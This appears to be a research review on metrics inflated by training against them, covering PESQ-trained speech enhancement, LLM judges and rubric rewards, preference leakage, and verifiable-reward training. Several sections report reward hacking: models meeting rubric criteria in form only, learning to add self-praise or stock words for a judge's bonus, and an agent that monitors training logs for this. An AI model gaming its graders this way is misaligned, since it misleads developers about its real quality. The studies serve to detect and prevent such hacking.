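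The medium weight looks harmless on most of these metrics and even beneficial on POLQA. But POLQA is PESQ's successor and works similarly, so it may share some of PESQ's errors. It also covers only 56% of the matched recordings because it requires a minimum length of speech.

For SEMamba, the metric term raised PESQ by just 0.07 on matched data and lowered it on mismatched data. The researchers suspect that $D$, which was also trained only on VoiceBank-DEMAND, did not generalize. For the version without the metric term, $D$'s average PESQ prediction was close to the real score on matched data (3.26 against 3.35) but further off on mismatched data (1.78 against 2.21).

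### What the listeners preferred

Twelve audio experts listened to pairs of clips through headphones in a soundproof booth and chose the one that sounded better overall, without knowing which model had produced either one. The clips came from 30 recordings in each test set and were adjusted to the same loudness. Each expert judged 48 pairs, for a total of 576 judgments, plus eight more pairs for practice and attention checks.

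The researchers summarized the choices among the three SB-SGMSE+ versions with a Bradley–Terry model. This gives each version a strength $s$ such that version $i$ beats version $j$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

The strengths were 0.534 without PESQ, 0.371 with the medium weight and 0.095 with the high weight. Listeners would therefore choose the version without PESQ over the medium-weight version about 59% of the time (0.534/(0.534 + 0.371)), and over the high-weight version about 85% of the time. They would choose the medium-weight version over the high-weight version about 80% of the time.

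The high weight raised PESQ by 0.82 on matched data, but listeners clearly liked the resulting speech less. In the 2024 study, the plain baseline, trained without PESQ in its loss, had improved on the noisy recordings by almost the same amount, 0.81, and that improvement was audible. The size of a PESQ gain is evidently a poor guide to how the speech sounds unless one also knows how the model was trained.

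The medium weight is harder to judge. On matched data, it raised PESQ by 0.65, but listeners chose it only about as often as the version without PESQ. They preferred the version without PESQ more clearly on mismatched data, where it won about 15 percentage points more of its comparisons than on matched data. A developer who tested only on VoiceBank-DEMAND could reasonably have concluded that a medium weight was safe.

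SEMamba showed the same pattern. Its two versions were close on matched data, and the one without the metric term gained about 15 points on mismatched data. Overall, listeners preferred the version without the term ($p = 0.030$). A preference this strong would arise about 3% of the time if listeners had no real preference. If SEMamba accounted for a quarter of the 576 judgments, this corresponds to a win rate of roughly 60%. The evidence is weaker than for the high PESQ weight, especially because a simple binomial test treats the judgments as independent, when in fact each person judged many pairs and three people heard each pair.

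None of the automatic metrics in the tables matched the listeners' judgements in every comparison. DistillMOS ranked the three SB-SGMSE+ versions in the same order as the listeners on both test sets, but on mismatched data it gave SEMamba a higher score with the metric term than without it. SI-SDR was always higher for the versions trained without PESQ, but it showed a six-decibel loss for the medium weight on matched data, where listeners heard little difference.

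The study covers two systems, with one trained model per setting, so some differences could come from chance variation between training runs. Audio experts may also notice artifacts that other users would not mind. Still, the study found no setting in which adding PESQ made listeners clearly prefer the result.

### Composite scores that consist mostly of PESQ

Papers on speech enhancement often report PESQ alongside three other scores: CSIG for distortion of the speech, CBAK for background noise and COVL for overall quality. They look like further confirmation, but each is a composite that includes PESQ. They go back to Hu and Loizou (2006), in *Evaluation of objective measures for speech enhancement*, who compared automatic measures with listeners' ratings of the same three aspects. The public script *metrics.py* calculates them as

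$$\text{CSIG} = 3.093 + 0.603\,\text{PESQ} - 1.029\,\text{LLR} - 0.009\,\text{WSS}$$

$$\text{CBAK} = 1.634 + 0.478\,\text{PESQ} + 0.063\,\text{segSNR} - 0.007\,\text{WSS}$$

$$\text{COVL} = 1.594 + 0.805\,\text{PESQ} - 0.512\,\text{LLR} - 0.007\,\text{WSS}$$

and limits each result to between 1 and 5. LLR (log-likelihood ratio) and WSS (weighted-slope spectral distance) measure differences between the spectra of the clean and processed speech. The segmental signal-to-noise ratio, segSNR, is an average over short stretches of the recording.

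The weights alone don't show how much each component matters, because the components have different ranges. A component that hardly varies between recordings contributes little to differences in the composite, whatever its weight. If the components vary independently, component $k$ with weight $w_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ supplies this share of the variance:

$$\text{share}_k = \frac{w_k^2\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2}$$

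Here is the calculation for COVL, with standard deviations chosen for illustration:

| Component | Weight (size) | Standard deviation | Product | Product squared | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | 0.805 | 0.9 | 0.725 | 0.525 | 91% |
| LLR | 0.512 | 0.435 | 0.223 | 0.050 | 9% |
| WSS | 0.007 | 6.6 | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0.4% |

In the recordings from both test sets, de Oliveira and colleagues found that PESQ accounted for 59.2% of the variance in CSIG, 69.0% in CBAK and 91.1% in COVL. The standard deviations in the example reproduce their CSIG and COVL shares almost exactly. If the components are independent, a 91.1% share means that COVL has a correlation of 0.95 with PESQ. The shares would change on other data, but when a paper reports gains on PESQ and all three composites, the four gains are largely the same gain.

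With the high-weight version of SB-SGMSE+, CSIG on matched data rose from 4.03 to 4.69 and COVL from 3.53 to 4.33, although listeners ranked this version last. CBAK also rose slightly, from 3.64 to 3.73, even though segSNR fell by 4.65 decibels. The fall in segSNR lowered CBAK by 0.29 (0.063 × 4.65), but the rise in PESQ added 0.39 (0.478 × 0.82).

Chao and colleagues evaluated SEMamba with PESQ, the three composites and STOI, an older version of ESTOI. Adding a step that increases contrast in the spectrum raised PESQ from 3.55 to 3.69 and COVL from 4.26 to 4.37. The COVL formula multiplies PESQ by 0.805, so the higher PESQ accounts for the entire rise in COVL (0.805 × 0.14 = 0.11). STOI was 0.96 with and without the step. CBAK fell from 3.95 to 3.63 despite the higher PESQ, so it did provide separate information here.

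### Replacing PESQ or combining it with other rewards

Training on a different metric does not remove the problem. Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, trained a small enhancement model to raise the score from a network that predicts human ratings, with PESQ held out. The predicted rating rose by 0.26 points, while PESQ fell by 0.23 and SI-SDR by 6.1 decibels. The drop in PESQ varied a lot between the three training runs. NISQA, another network that predicts ratings, rose by 0.34, so a developer using it as the second metric would have thought the improvement was confirmed. The study had no listening test to show which metric was right.

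Several rewards together may be harder to exploit than one. When *FlowSE-GRPO* (2026) trained on DNSMOS alone, that score rose implausibly. It then combined DNSMOS with measures of speaker similarity and similarity to the clean speech, and all three scores improved. But the model was trained on all three, so these gains are weak evidence that the speech sounds better.

Listening tests provide more direct support for combining rewards. *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) combined word error rate with DNSMOS and UTMOS, two predictors of human ratings. Listeners preferred the model trained on the combination to the versions trained on any one of the three. However, only a comparison with the base model can show how much the training itself improved the sound.

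## Language models rewarded and graded by the same judge or rubric

A speech metric can compare enhanced audio with a clean recording. Most questions people ask a language model have no single right answer to compare with, so developers use another language model, the judge, to assess the response. If the same judge also supplies the reward during training, its errors affect both the model and the reported score.

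### How a judge's verdict becomes a reward

Judges score open-ended answers in three main ways. A judge can rate one answer, for example from 1 to 5. It can compare two answers to the same question, which gives each model a win rate, as in the benchmarks Arena-Hard (500 difficult questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions). Or it can check an answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. In HealthBench, for example, physicians wrote the rubrics for 5,000 medical conversations.

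Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain how a rubric produces a reward. For each criterion $k$, the judge decides whether the answer meets it ($g_k = 1$) or not ($g_k = 0$). If every criterion describes something desirable and has a weight $w_k$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for listing at least three symptoms, 3 for advising a doctor's visit and 2 for having no medical errors. An answer that meets the first two criteria but makes a dangerous mistake scores 0.8 out of 1.

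Training then works as in Flow-GRPO, with a group of 16 answers to each question. A developer who uses the same judge and rubrics to score answers to new questions is reporting a metric the model was trained on.

### Length

Judges tend to give longer answers higher scores, which is partly reasonable because people often prefer them too. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined 889 pairs of answers that users of the website Chatbot Arena had voted on. Always choosing the longer answer matched the users' choice 65.1% of the time. But a judge may also raise the score when training makes answers longer without making them more useful.

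*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained two versions of a small Qwen chat model, one with an ordinary reward model and the other with PrefBERT, a much smaller network that compares the answer with a reference. GPT-4 rated the two versions almost identically, at 3.99 and 3.98 out of 5. Human evaluation showed that the version trained with the ordinary reward model wrote long, wordy answers, which probably inflated its GPT-4 rating.

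### Judges that favour their relatives

A judge may also overrate its own answers or those of related models. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* found such a bias, but it was the same before and after training, so it cancelled out of the measured gain. The bias does not cancel out if training makes a model write more like the judge.

Developers often train a "student" model on answers written by a stronger model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when that stronger model, or a relative of it, later judges the student. The judge may give higher scores for habits the student copied from the stronger model. This can happen even if the judge played no part in the training reward, so an audit that looks only at rewards will miss the connection between the judge and the training data.

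Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate student on each set of answers, then had the same three models judge the students against each other. If $\text{WR}(i,j)$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives the student of model $i$, the excess for student $i$ is

$$\frac{\text{WR}(i,i)-\text{AVG}(i,j)}{\text{AVG}(i,j)}, \qquad \text{AVG}(i,j)=\frac{\text{WR}(i,i)+\text{WR}(i,j)}{2}$$

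The preference leakage score is the average excess for the two students in a pair. If each student wins 60% of the time with its own judge and 40% with the other judge, the score is 20%.

| Pair of models, each both teacher and judge | Students built on Mistral 7B | Students built on Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
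| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score measures only how far two judges disagree about each other's students. If GPT-4o and Llama reward the same style, the score will be near zero even when human readers dislike that style, so the last row does not show that the two judges are unbiased.

The leakage decreased as the relationship between teacher and judge became more distant:

| Relationship between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
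|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The last figure may be low partly because the older models are less consistent judges, and random verdicts pull every win rate towards 50%.

How the student learns also matters. When the related model only chose the better of two existing answers for the student to learn from, the score was 5.2%. Mixing in data from other sources reduced the leakage roughly in proportion to the amount added, with no safe threshold. Leakage was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics problems.

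Much of the effect comes from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their characteristic style but keep their content, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably tell which answers came from their own students, but a small classifier identified the right student 82.4% of the time. Asking a judge whether it recognises a model's writing is therefore a poor test for leakage.

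The evidence from human preferences is more limited. AlpacaEval 2.0, with a GPT-4 model as judge, ranked that same model one place higher than human voters on LMArena did. It ranked three Vicuna models, related students of GPT-4, an average of 1.33 places higher. Four models are too few to establish the size of either bias. Li and colleagues also collected human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a related student of GPT-4. GPT-4 wrongly favoured the student 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly favoured the other model. Changing the judge's instructions did not reduce this difference, but adjusting its scores with a separate calibration set reduced it to 7.3 points.

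### Rubric criteria met in form only

Rubrics are supposed to leave less room for such preferences, because the judge answers many narrow questions instead of giving an overall impression. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested how well this holds during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, on medical or scientific questions, using either the cheap GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge.

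A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share, weighted by points, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three models rejected.

| Subject | Training judge | Agreement with panel before training | New credits the panel rejected |
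|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15% to 21% throughout |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19% to 28% throughout |

The 82.9% agreement overstates GPT-4o-mini's reliability as a judge, because most of it came from criteria that the answers plainly failed. The untrained model met 25% to 29% of the medical criteria. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%, so about a third of the credits it gave were wrong before training. Training made the wrongly credited kinds of answer more common. Two larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed almost the same rise.

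Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit by the cause of the error. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of a compound requirement. In 35%, the judge inferred something that the answer never stated. In the other 29%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required claim. For example, one criterion requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. An answer that only discusses blood volume in pregnancy should fail, but a lenient judge may pass it.

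GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same. Because the stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes, using a stronger judge as the only check on a weaker one calls for caution.

Training with the weak judge still helped the medical model. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, graded by GPT-4.1 with the physicians' rubrics, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The weak judge's reward did not indicate that training should stop. The version trained with the stronger judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316.

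Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that needs no second judge. At each checkpoint, the model writes answers with the rubric in view. One then calculates how likely the same model is to write each answer $y$ to question $x$ with and without the rubric $C$:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). As $\Delta$ approaches zero, the model writes more as if it had seen the rubric. Within each run, $\Delta$ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it. It can help a developer decide when to stop, but it does not measure how much of the gain is real, and it cannot detect anything that the rubric omits.

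### When the rubric leaves out part of quality

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse answers. For the medical model trained with the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare its answers with the base model's, with and without the rubric. With the rubric, the panel favoured the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three judges favoured the base model on 78.4%. These are their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7:

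| Aspect | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that it's easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. In a sample of the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. During training, the answers went from meeting 27.6% of the "presence" criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share of fault criteria they met fell slightly. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

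The comparison without the rubric was also biased, in favour of the base model's shorter answers. The judges were instructed to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, fully accurate answer, which may be sound advice for medicine. On HealthBench questions, where the rubrics put more weight on faults, the trained model's overall rating was only 0.24 points lower than the base model's. No physicians compared the two models' answers, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

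Several groups are trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training, and *Rubric Dropout* randomly omits some criteria at each step. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses, where possible, criteria that a program can check, and shows the judge only the material it needs for each criterion.

### A controlled experiment with a biased judge

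Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model has exploited or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known bias themselves. One copy of the model Qwen3.5-27B graded each answer against its rubric. Another copy looked only for a chosen feature and added a bonus if it was there:

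$$J_{\text{reward}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, a fixed format, a friendly or blessing tone, and praise of the answer itself. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on the combined reward while tracking the clean score separately. They tested each feature on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks.

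In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. The gap between the two scores equals half the share of answers that earn the bonus, so it cannot exceed 0.5. Wang and colleagues dated the start of hacking to the point where the gap reached about 0.08 to 0.12 and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. This point fell between steps 68 and 478, depending on the run.

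Once hacking began, it could spread quickly. In the HealthBench run that rewarded particular words, the share of high-scoring answers containing them rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The model generally found a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. In the two runs without hacking, the feature was rare for that kind of task, and the model may not have come across it in time.

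Separate tests of the models trained on HealthBench show what the bonus cost:

| Training | HealthBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| Clean judge | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Bonus for particular words | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Bonus for tone | 43.2 | 10.7 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 |

Most of the damage barely showed in Arena-Hard scores. On VerInstruct, the model that learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on a strict test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 after clean training. Yet it scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, higher than the cleanly trained model's 8.5. A developer who used Arena-Hard as the held-out metric would have chosen the model that was worse at following instructions.

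Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that looks for hacking in training logs. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and combined scores, but not the clean score. It compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what changed, and searches the steps in between to find when the change began. The best version of the agent found hacking in all six runs and identified when it began to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each sampled step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Since all six runs contained hacking, the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

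Humans validated the clean judge on only a small sample. Two of the researchers divided the answers from 24 sampled training steps between them and graded them with the same rubrics. Their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about the size of the gap used to date the start of hacking. Random errors of this size would average out over many answers, but a consistent bias would not. Separately, five of the researchers labelled 120 answers without knowing which stage of training they came from, and largely agreed on whether the added feature was visible. This supports the dating of the hacking, but it did not measure the quality of the answers.

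### BLEU as a crude but useful reward

A simple metric can still be a good reward. Chang and colleagues trained three base models with BLEU as the reward, using reference answers in place of reference translations. Before training, they found that BLEU, given five references written by strong language models, matched users' votes from Chatbot Arena 74.2% of the time, only slightly less often than two large reward models.

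They used the 5,000 prompts, out of 50,000, on which the base model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. For comparison, they also trained models on an 8-billion-parameter reward model, on random rewards and by direct imitation of the references. GPT-4.1-mini then judged the results on four benchmarks. These are the average scores:

| Base model | Untrained | Random reward | Imitation | Reward model | BLEU |
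|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 35.3 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 25.8 | 32.2 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | – | 33.2 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

GPT-4.1-mini is a much better check here than a second word-matching metric would be, because it does not score by counting matching words. A little overlap remains because ChatGPT and other language models wrote about half of the references, so some preference leakage is possible, but it is unlikely to explain the larger Qwen model's ten-point gain.

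Chang and colleagues also had two of the paper's authors, who had not seen any outputs before, compare 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The two annotators did not know which model had written which answer, and telltale openings such as "Certainly!" and "Sure!" had been removed. One annotator rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. In the 63 pairs where both had a clear preference, they agreed only moderately better than chance (a kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

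These percentages include ties, so the BLEU-trained model did not necessarily win most comparisons. The second annotator preferred the reward-model version in 47.5% of pairs, so that version may have won more often if there were many ties. The result supports the claim that the two rewards work about equally well, but it does not show how much either improved on the base model, because the annotators never saw the base model's answers.

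The PrefBERT study by Li and colleagues had a less favourable result with ROUGE-L, another word-matching metric. Training on it lowered GPT-4's rating of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 3.59 to 3.37, and that of a 1.5-billion-parameter one from 3.21 to 2.62. The references may be the reason, since a word-matching reward can teach a model little if the model already writes better answers than the references. These included Reddit posts and answers from an older OpenAI model, and the starting models were already trained to chat. Training the models to imitate the same references directly lowered the ratings even further, to about 2.6 for both, whereas imitation helped in Chang and colleagues' experiments.

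### Choosing a second judge

Developers often justify a judge by showing that it agrees with another judge or with people. For example, *WorldGenBench* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored image generators with checklists that GPT-4o had drafted. Average scores from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.77 and 0.92 on the benchmark's two parts, which the paper took as evidence against "loop bias". This agreement supports using either judge to rank ordinary generators, but it doesn't show how the judges would score a generator trained on the checklists.

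Mahmoud and colleagues found a large difference during training between two judges that had agreed with medical experts to a similar degree. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the experts was 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B's was 80.2. The experts had labelled answers from older GPT-4 models, which had not trained on either judge. By the end of training, the panel was rejecting 65% of GPT-4o-mini's new credits and at most 21% of GPT-OSS-120B's.

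A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers depends on which mistakes those answers contain. Suppose a model's answers meet 30% of the criteria, and the judge credits 75% of the criteria that are met and 15% of those that are not. The judge is right about 82% of the criteria and gives the model a score of 33%. Training then raises the share of criteria met to 35%, but it also makes the answers look more convincing on the unmet criteria, and the same judge now credits 40% of those. The score rises to about 52%, a gain of 19 points, of which only 5 are real.

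A second judge therefore has to prove itself on the trained model's answers. A reasonable procedure is:

1. List every model that wrote training answers, ranked them, drafted the rubrics or supplied the reward. Exclude those models, any models trained on their outputs, and others from the same series.
2. Choose judges from at least two other families, each at least as capable as the training judge. Report their scores separately, because an average can hide opposite errors.
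3. Change the question as well as the judge. If the reward came from a rubric, have the new judges compare whole answers without it, with neutral instructions that cover accuracy, relevance and unnecessary length. Show each pair in both orders.
4. Read answers from early and late in training side by side. Look for new habits, such as stock phrases, extra headings or claims that the answer meets every requirement, and check whether the judges reward them.
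5. Have people label a blinded sample of answers from both the base model and the trained model. As in Bhatnagar's study of Flow-GRPO, check that the judge accepts about the same share of good answers, and of bad ones, for both models.
6. Repeat the human check after further training. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the share of wrong new credits rose by 26 percentage points between the first checkpoint and the last.

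## Language models trained on tasks of the same kind as the test

Many mathematics and programming tasks need no judge, because a program can check the result. Developers usually use the same check as both the training reward and the test metric. This complete overlap does less harm than training on COMET or on a judge's ratings. Tests of how a model behaves are more of a problem, because developers can create an overlap just by training on situations that resemble the test.

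### Rewards that check the answer

Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a group of solutions to each problem. A program extracts the final answer from each one, compares it with the reference answer, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, it runs the model's code on test cases instead. Training then works as in Flow-GRPO.

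If quality means getting the answer right, the error term in $m = q + e$ is zero for nearly every solution, because an answer that matches the reference is right. COMET's scores are at least slightly wrong for almost every translation, so a model trained against an answer checker has far fewer errors to exploit than one trained against COMET. Checks on code are weaker than answer checks, since a program can pass every test case and fail on other inputs, or pass by exiting before the tests run.

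A rise in the score can still be misleading. The model may have learned the answer format, or the program that extracts its answers may misread them. The model may also have been trained on one familiar type of problem, or the test problems may have appeared in its earlier training data.

### The answer format

A small experiment from 2026 measured how much depends on the extraction program. It used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small chat model, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The prompt told the model to put its final answer in tags. The untrained model wrote 500 solutions, and Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as judge, found 140 of them correct. The judge had agreed with hand labels on 48 of 50 solutions. Three extraction programs scored the same 500 solutions:

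| What the program accepts | Correct solutions credited | Wrong solutions credited | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right number anywhere in the text | 135 of 140 | 57 of 360 | 38.4% |
| The right number as the last number | 128 of 140 | 5 of 360 | 26.6% |
| The right number inside the tags | 44 of 140 | 2 of 360 | 9.2% |

If training taught this model only to use the tags, the third program would count all 140 correct solutions, and the reported accuracy would rise from 9% to about 28% even though the model had not improved at mathematics.

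In an earlier part of the same study, the experimenter had trained the model on 100 problems with three different rewards:

| Reward | Reward score | Last-number accuracy | Solutions with tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the tags | 43.8% → 100% | 22.8% → 2.5% | 43.8% → 100% |
| Right number anywhere | 37.7% → 49.8% | 25.8% → 33.5% | 39.0% → 6.2% |
| Both, weighted 70% to the number | 38.1% → 57.0% | 25.8% → 32.5% | 39.0% → 83.8% |

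The second run succeeded by its own reward and by last-number accuracy, but it would have looked like a failure if scored by a program that reads only tagged answers. That program could have credited at most 6.2% of the final solutions, compared with 9.2% before training.

A later run used last-number accuracy as the reward. That score rose from 26.5% to 32.5% when the model sampled its words at random. When the model always chose the most likely next word and Claude Haiku judged the answers, accuracy on 50 problems fell from 46% to 32%. All of these results come from runs with a single random seed, and the drop in judged accuracy is seven problems, which could be chance. The evidence for errors in the extraction programs is stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the rewards.

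Larger models show a similar effect. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen2.5 base models did much worse on mathematics when the prompt used the official chat template, a fixed layout for conversations. Much of the apparent gain from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only brought it back to the base model's score without the template. A fair comparison therefore tests the base model with its best prompt format. It also reports how many answers the extraction program could not read before and after training.

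### Practice on the test task

A model can also get better at a type of question without having seen any test item. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied how much this distorted comparisons between the language models of the time. They took 56 base models and estimated the lead of those trained after November 2023, when developers had begun to mix instructions and question-answering data into early training. Their formula for accuracy was

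$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where $C$ is the computation used in training, $c_e$ is the point at which accuracy begins to rise above random guessing, $r$ is the accuracy of guessing, and $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 on GSM8K.

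Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K, and tested it again. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the remaining differences between the two groups were small and not statistically significant. On GSM8K, a model's rank changed by 7.7 places on average.

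Two further experiments support their explanation. Giving the practice to only some older models reproduced the lead, and giving it to all of them removed it. Newer models also had no clear advantage on MMLU when the test compared how likely the model found each possible answer, without listing the answers as options A to D. On two other benchmarks, newer models had no lead in the original format but gained one when the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. Leaked answers would not explain this pattern well. The newer models had probably become better at multiple-choice questions rather than more knowledgeable.

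Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider it cheating to train on tasks of the same kind as the test. They recommend giving all models enough of this training before comparing them. Someone judging a new training method can do the equivalent by fine-tuning the base model on ordinary examples of the test task and seeing how much of the gain appears. This control requires suitable data and extra computation. A lead that disappears under it was not necessarily worthless, because if users need answers to multiple-choice questions, a model that can give them without further training is more useful.

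### Random rewards as a control

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how much of a gain depends on the reward being right. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, on the same problems with five rewards. These are the gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, where the base model scored 49.4%:

| Reward | What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in points |
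|---|---|---|
| True answers | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The base model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | A wrong answer that had won the majority vote | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Training with coin-toss rewards produced 21.4 of the 29 points gained by training on correct answers, so only 7.7 points depended on the information in the reward. This subtraction is approximate because the two kinds of training may overlap in what they change, but it gives a far better estimate of the gain from learning from correct answers than the 29 points a reader would infer from the first row alone.

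The effect depended on the model. OLMo 2 improved substantially only with true answers, and random or wrong rewards generally left Llama models unchanged or made them worse. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend testing new training methods on several model families.

Qwen's tendency to write Python code may explain part of the gain. The base model wrote code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code. These solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training on random or wrong rewards, more than 90% of solutions contained code. Unless training also made the code solutions more accurate, writing code every time would raise the score by only 11.5 points, to 60.9%. The switch to code would then account for at most about half of the gain from random rewards.

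Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits because of a safeguard in the training algorithm, which stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved too far, typically by 20%. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the safeguard never blocks increases. If random updates push the probability below the lower limit of 0.68, the safeguard blocks further decreases but still allows increases, so the probability tends to recover. Over many updates, tokens that were already likely become more likely.

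The cause is still in dispute. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated that this bias is too weak to teach the model anything directly, and argued that the safeguard instead makes the model's answers less varied, which helps only in some conditions. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, so a peculiarity of Qwen-Math cannot be the whole explanation. They cite an opposing study by Oertell and colleagues, in which random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm. Developers can use the control without settling this dispute, because a gain from a new reward is not evidence for that reward if random rewards produce at least as large a gain on the same model.

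### Leaked problems

Wu and colleagues suspected that the base model had seen many MATH-500 problems before. They gave it the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often it reproduced the rest word for word:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

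Qwen gave the right answer to 53.6% of incomplete MATH-500 problems, which is hard to explain without memorization. On LiveMathBench problems, which were newer than the model, this figure fell to 2%.

The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, such as long expressions with fractions and powers. Exact answers often had many decimals, so they gave partial credit for an answer $a$ close to the correct value $b$:

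$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. They trained on 700 problems and tested on 300 others. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen. Random rewards gave at most small and unstable gains, and rewarding bad answers made its performance collapse.

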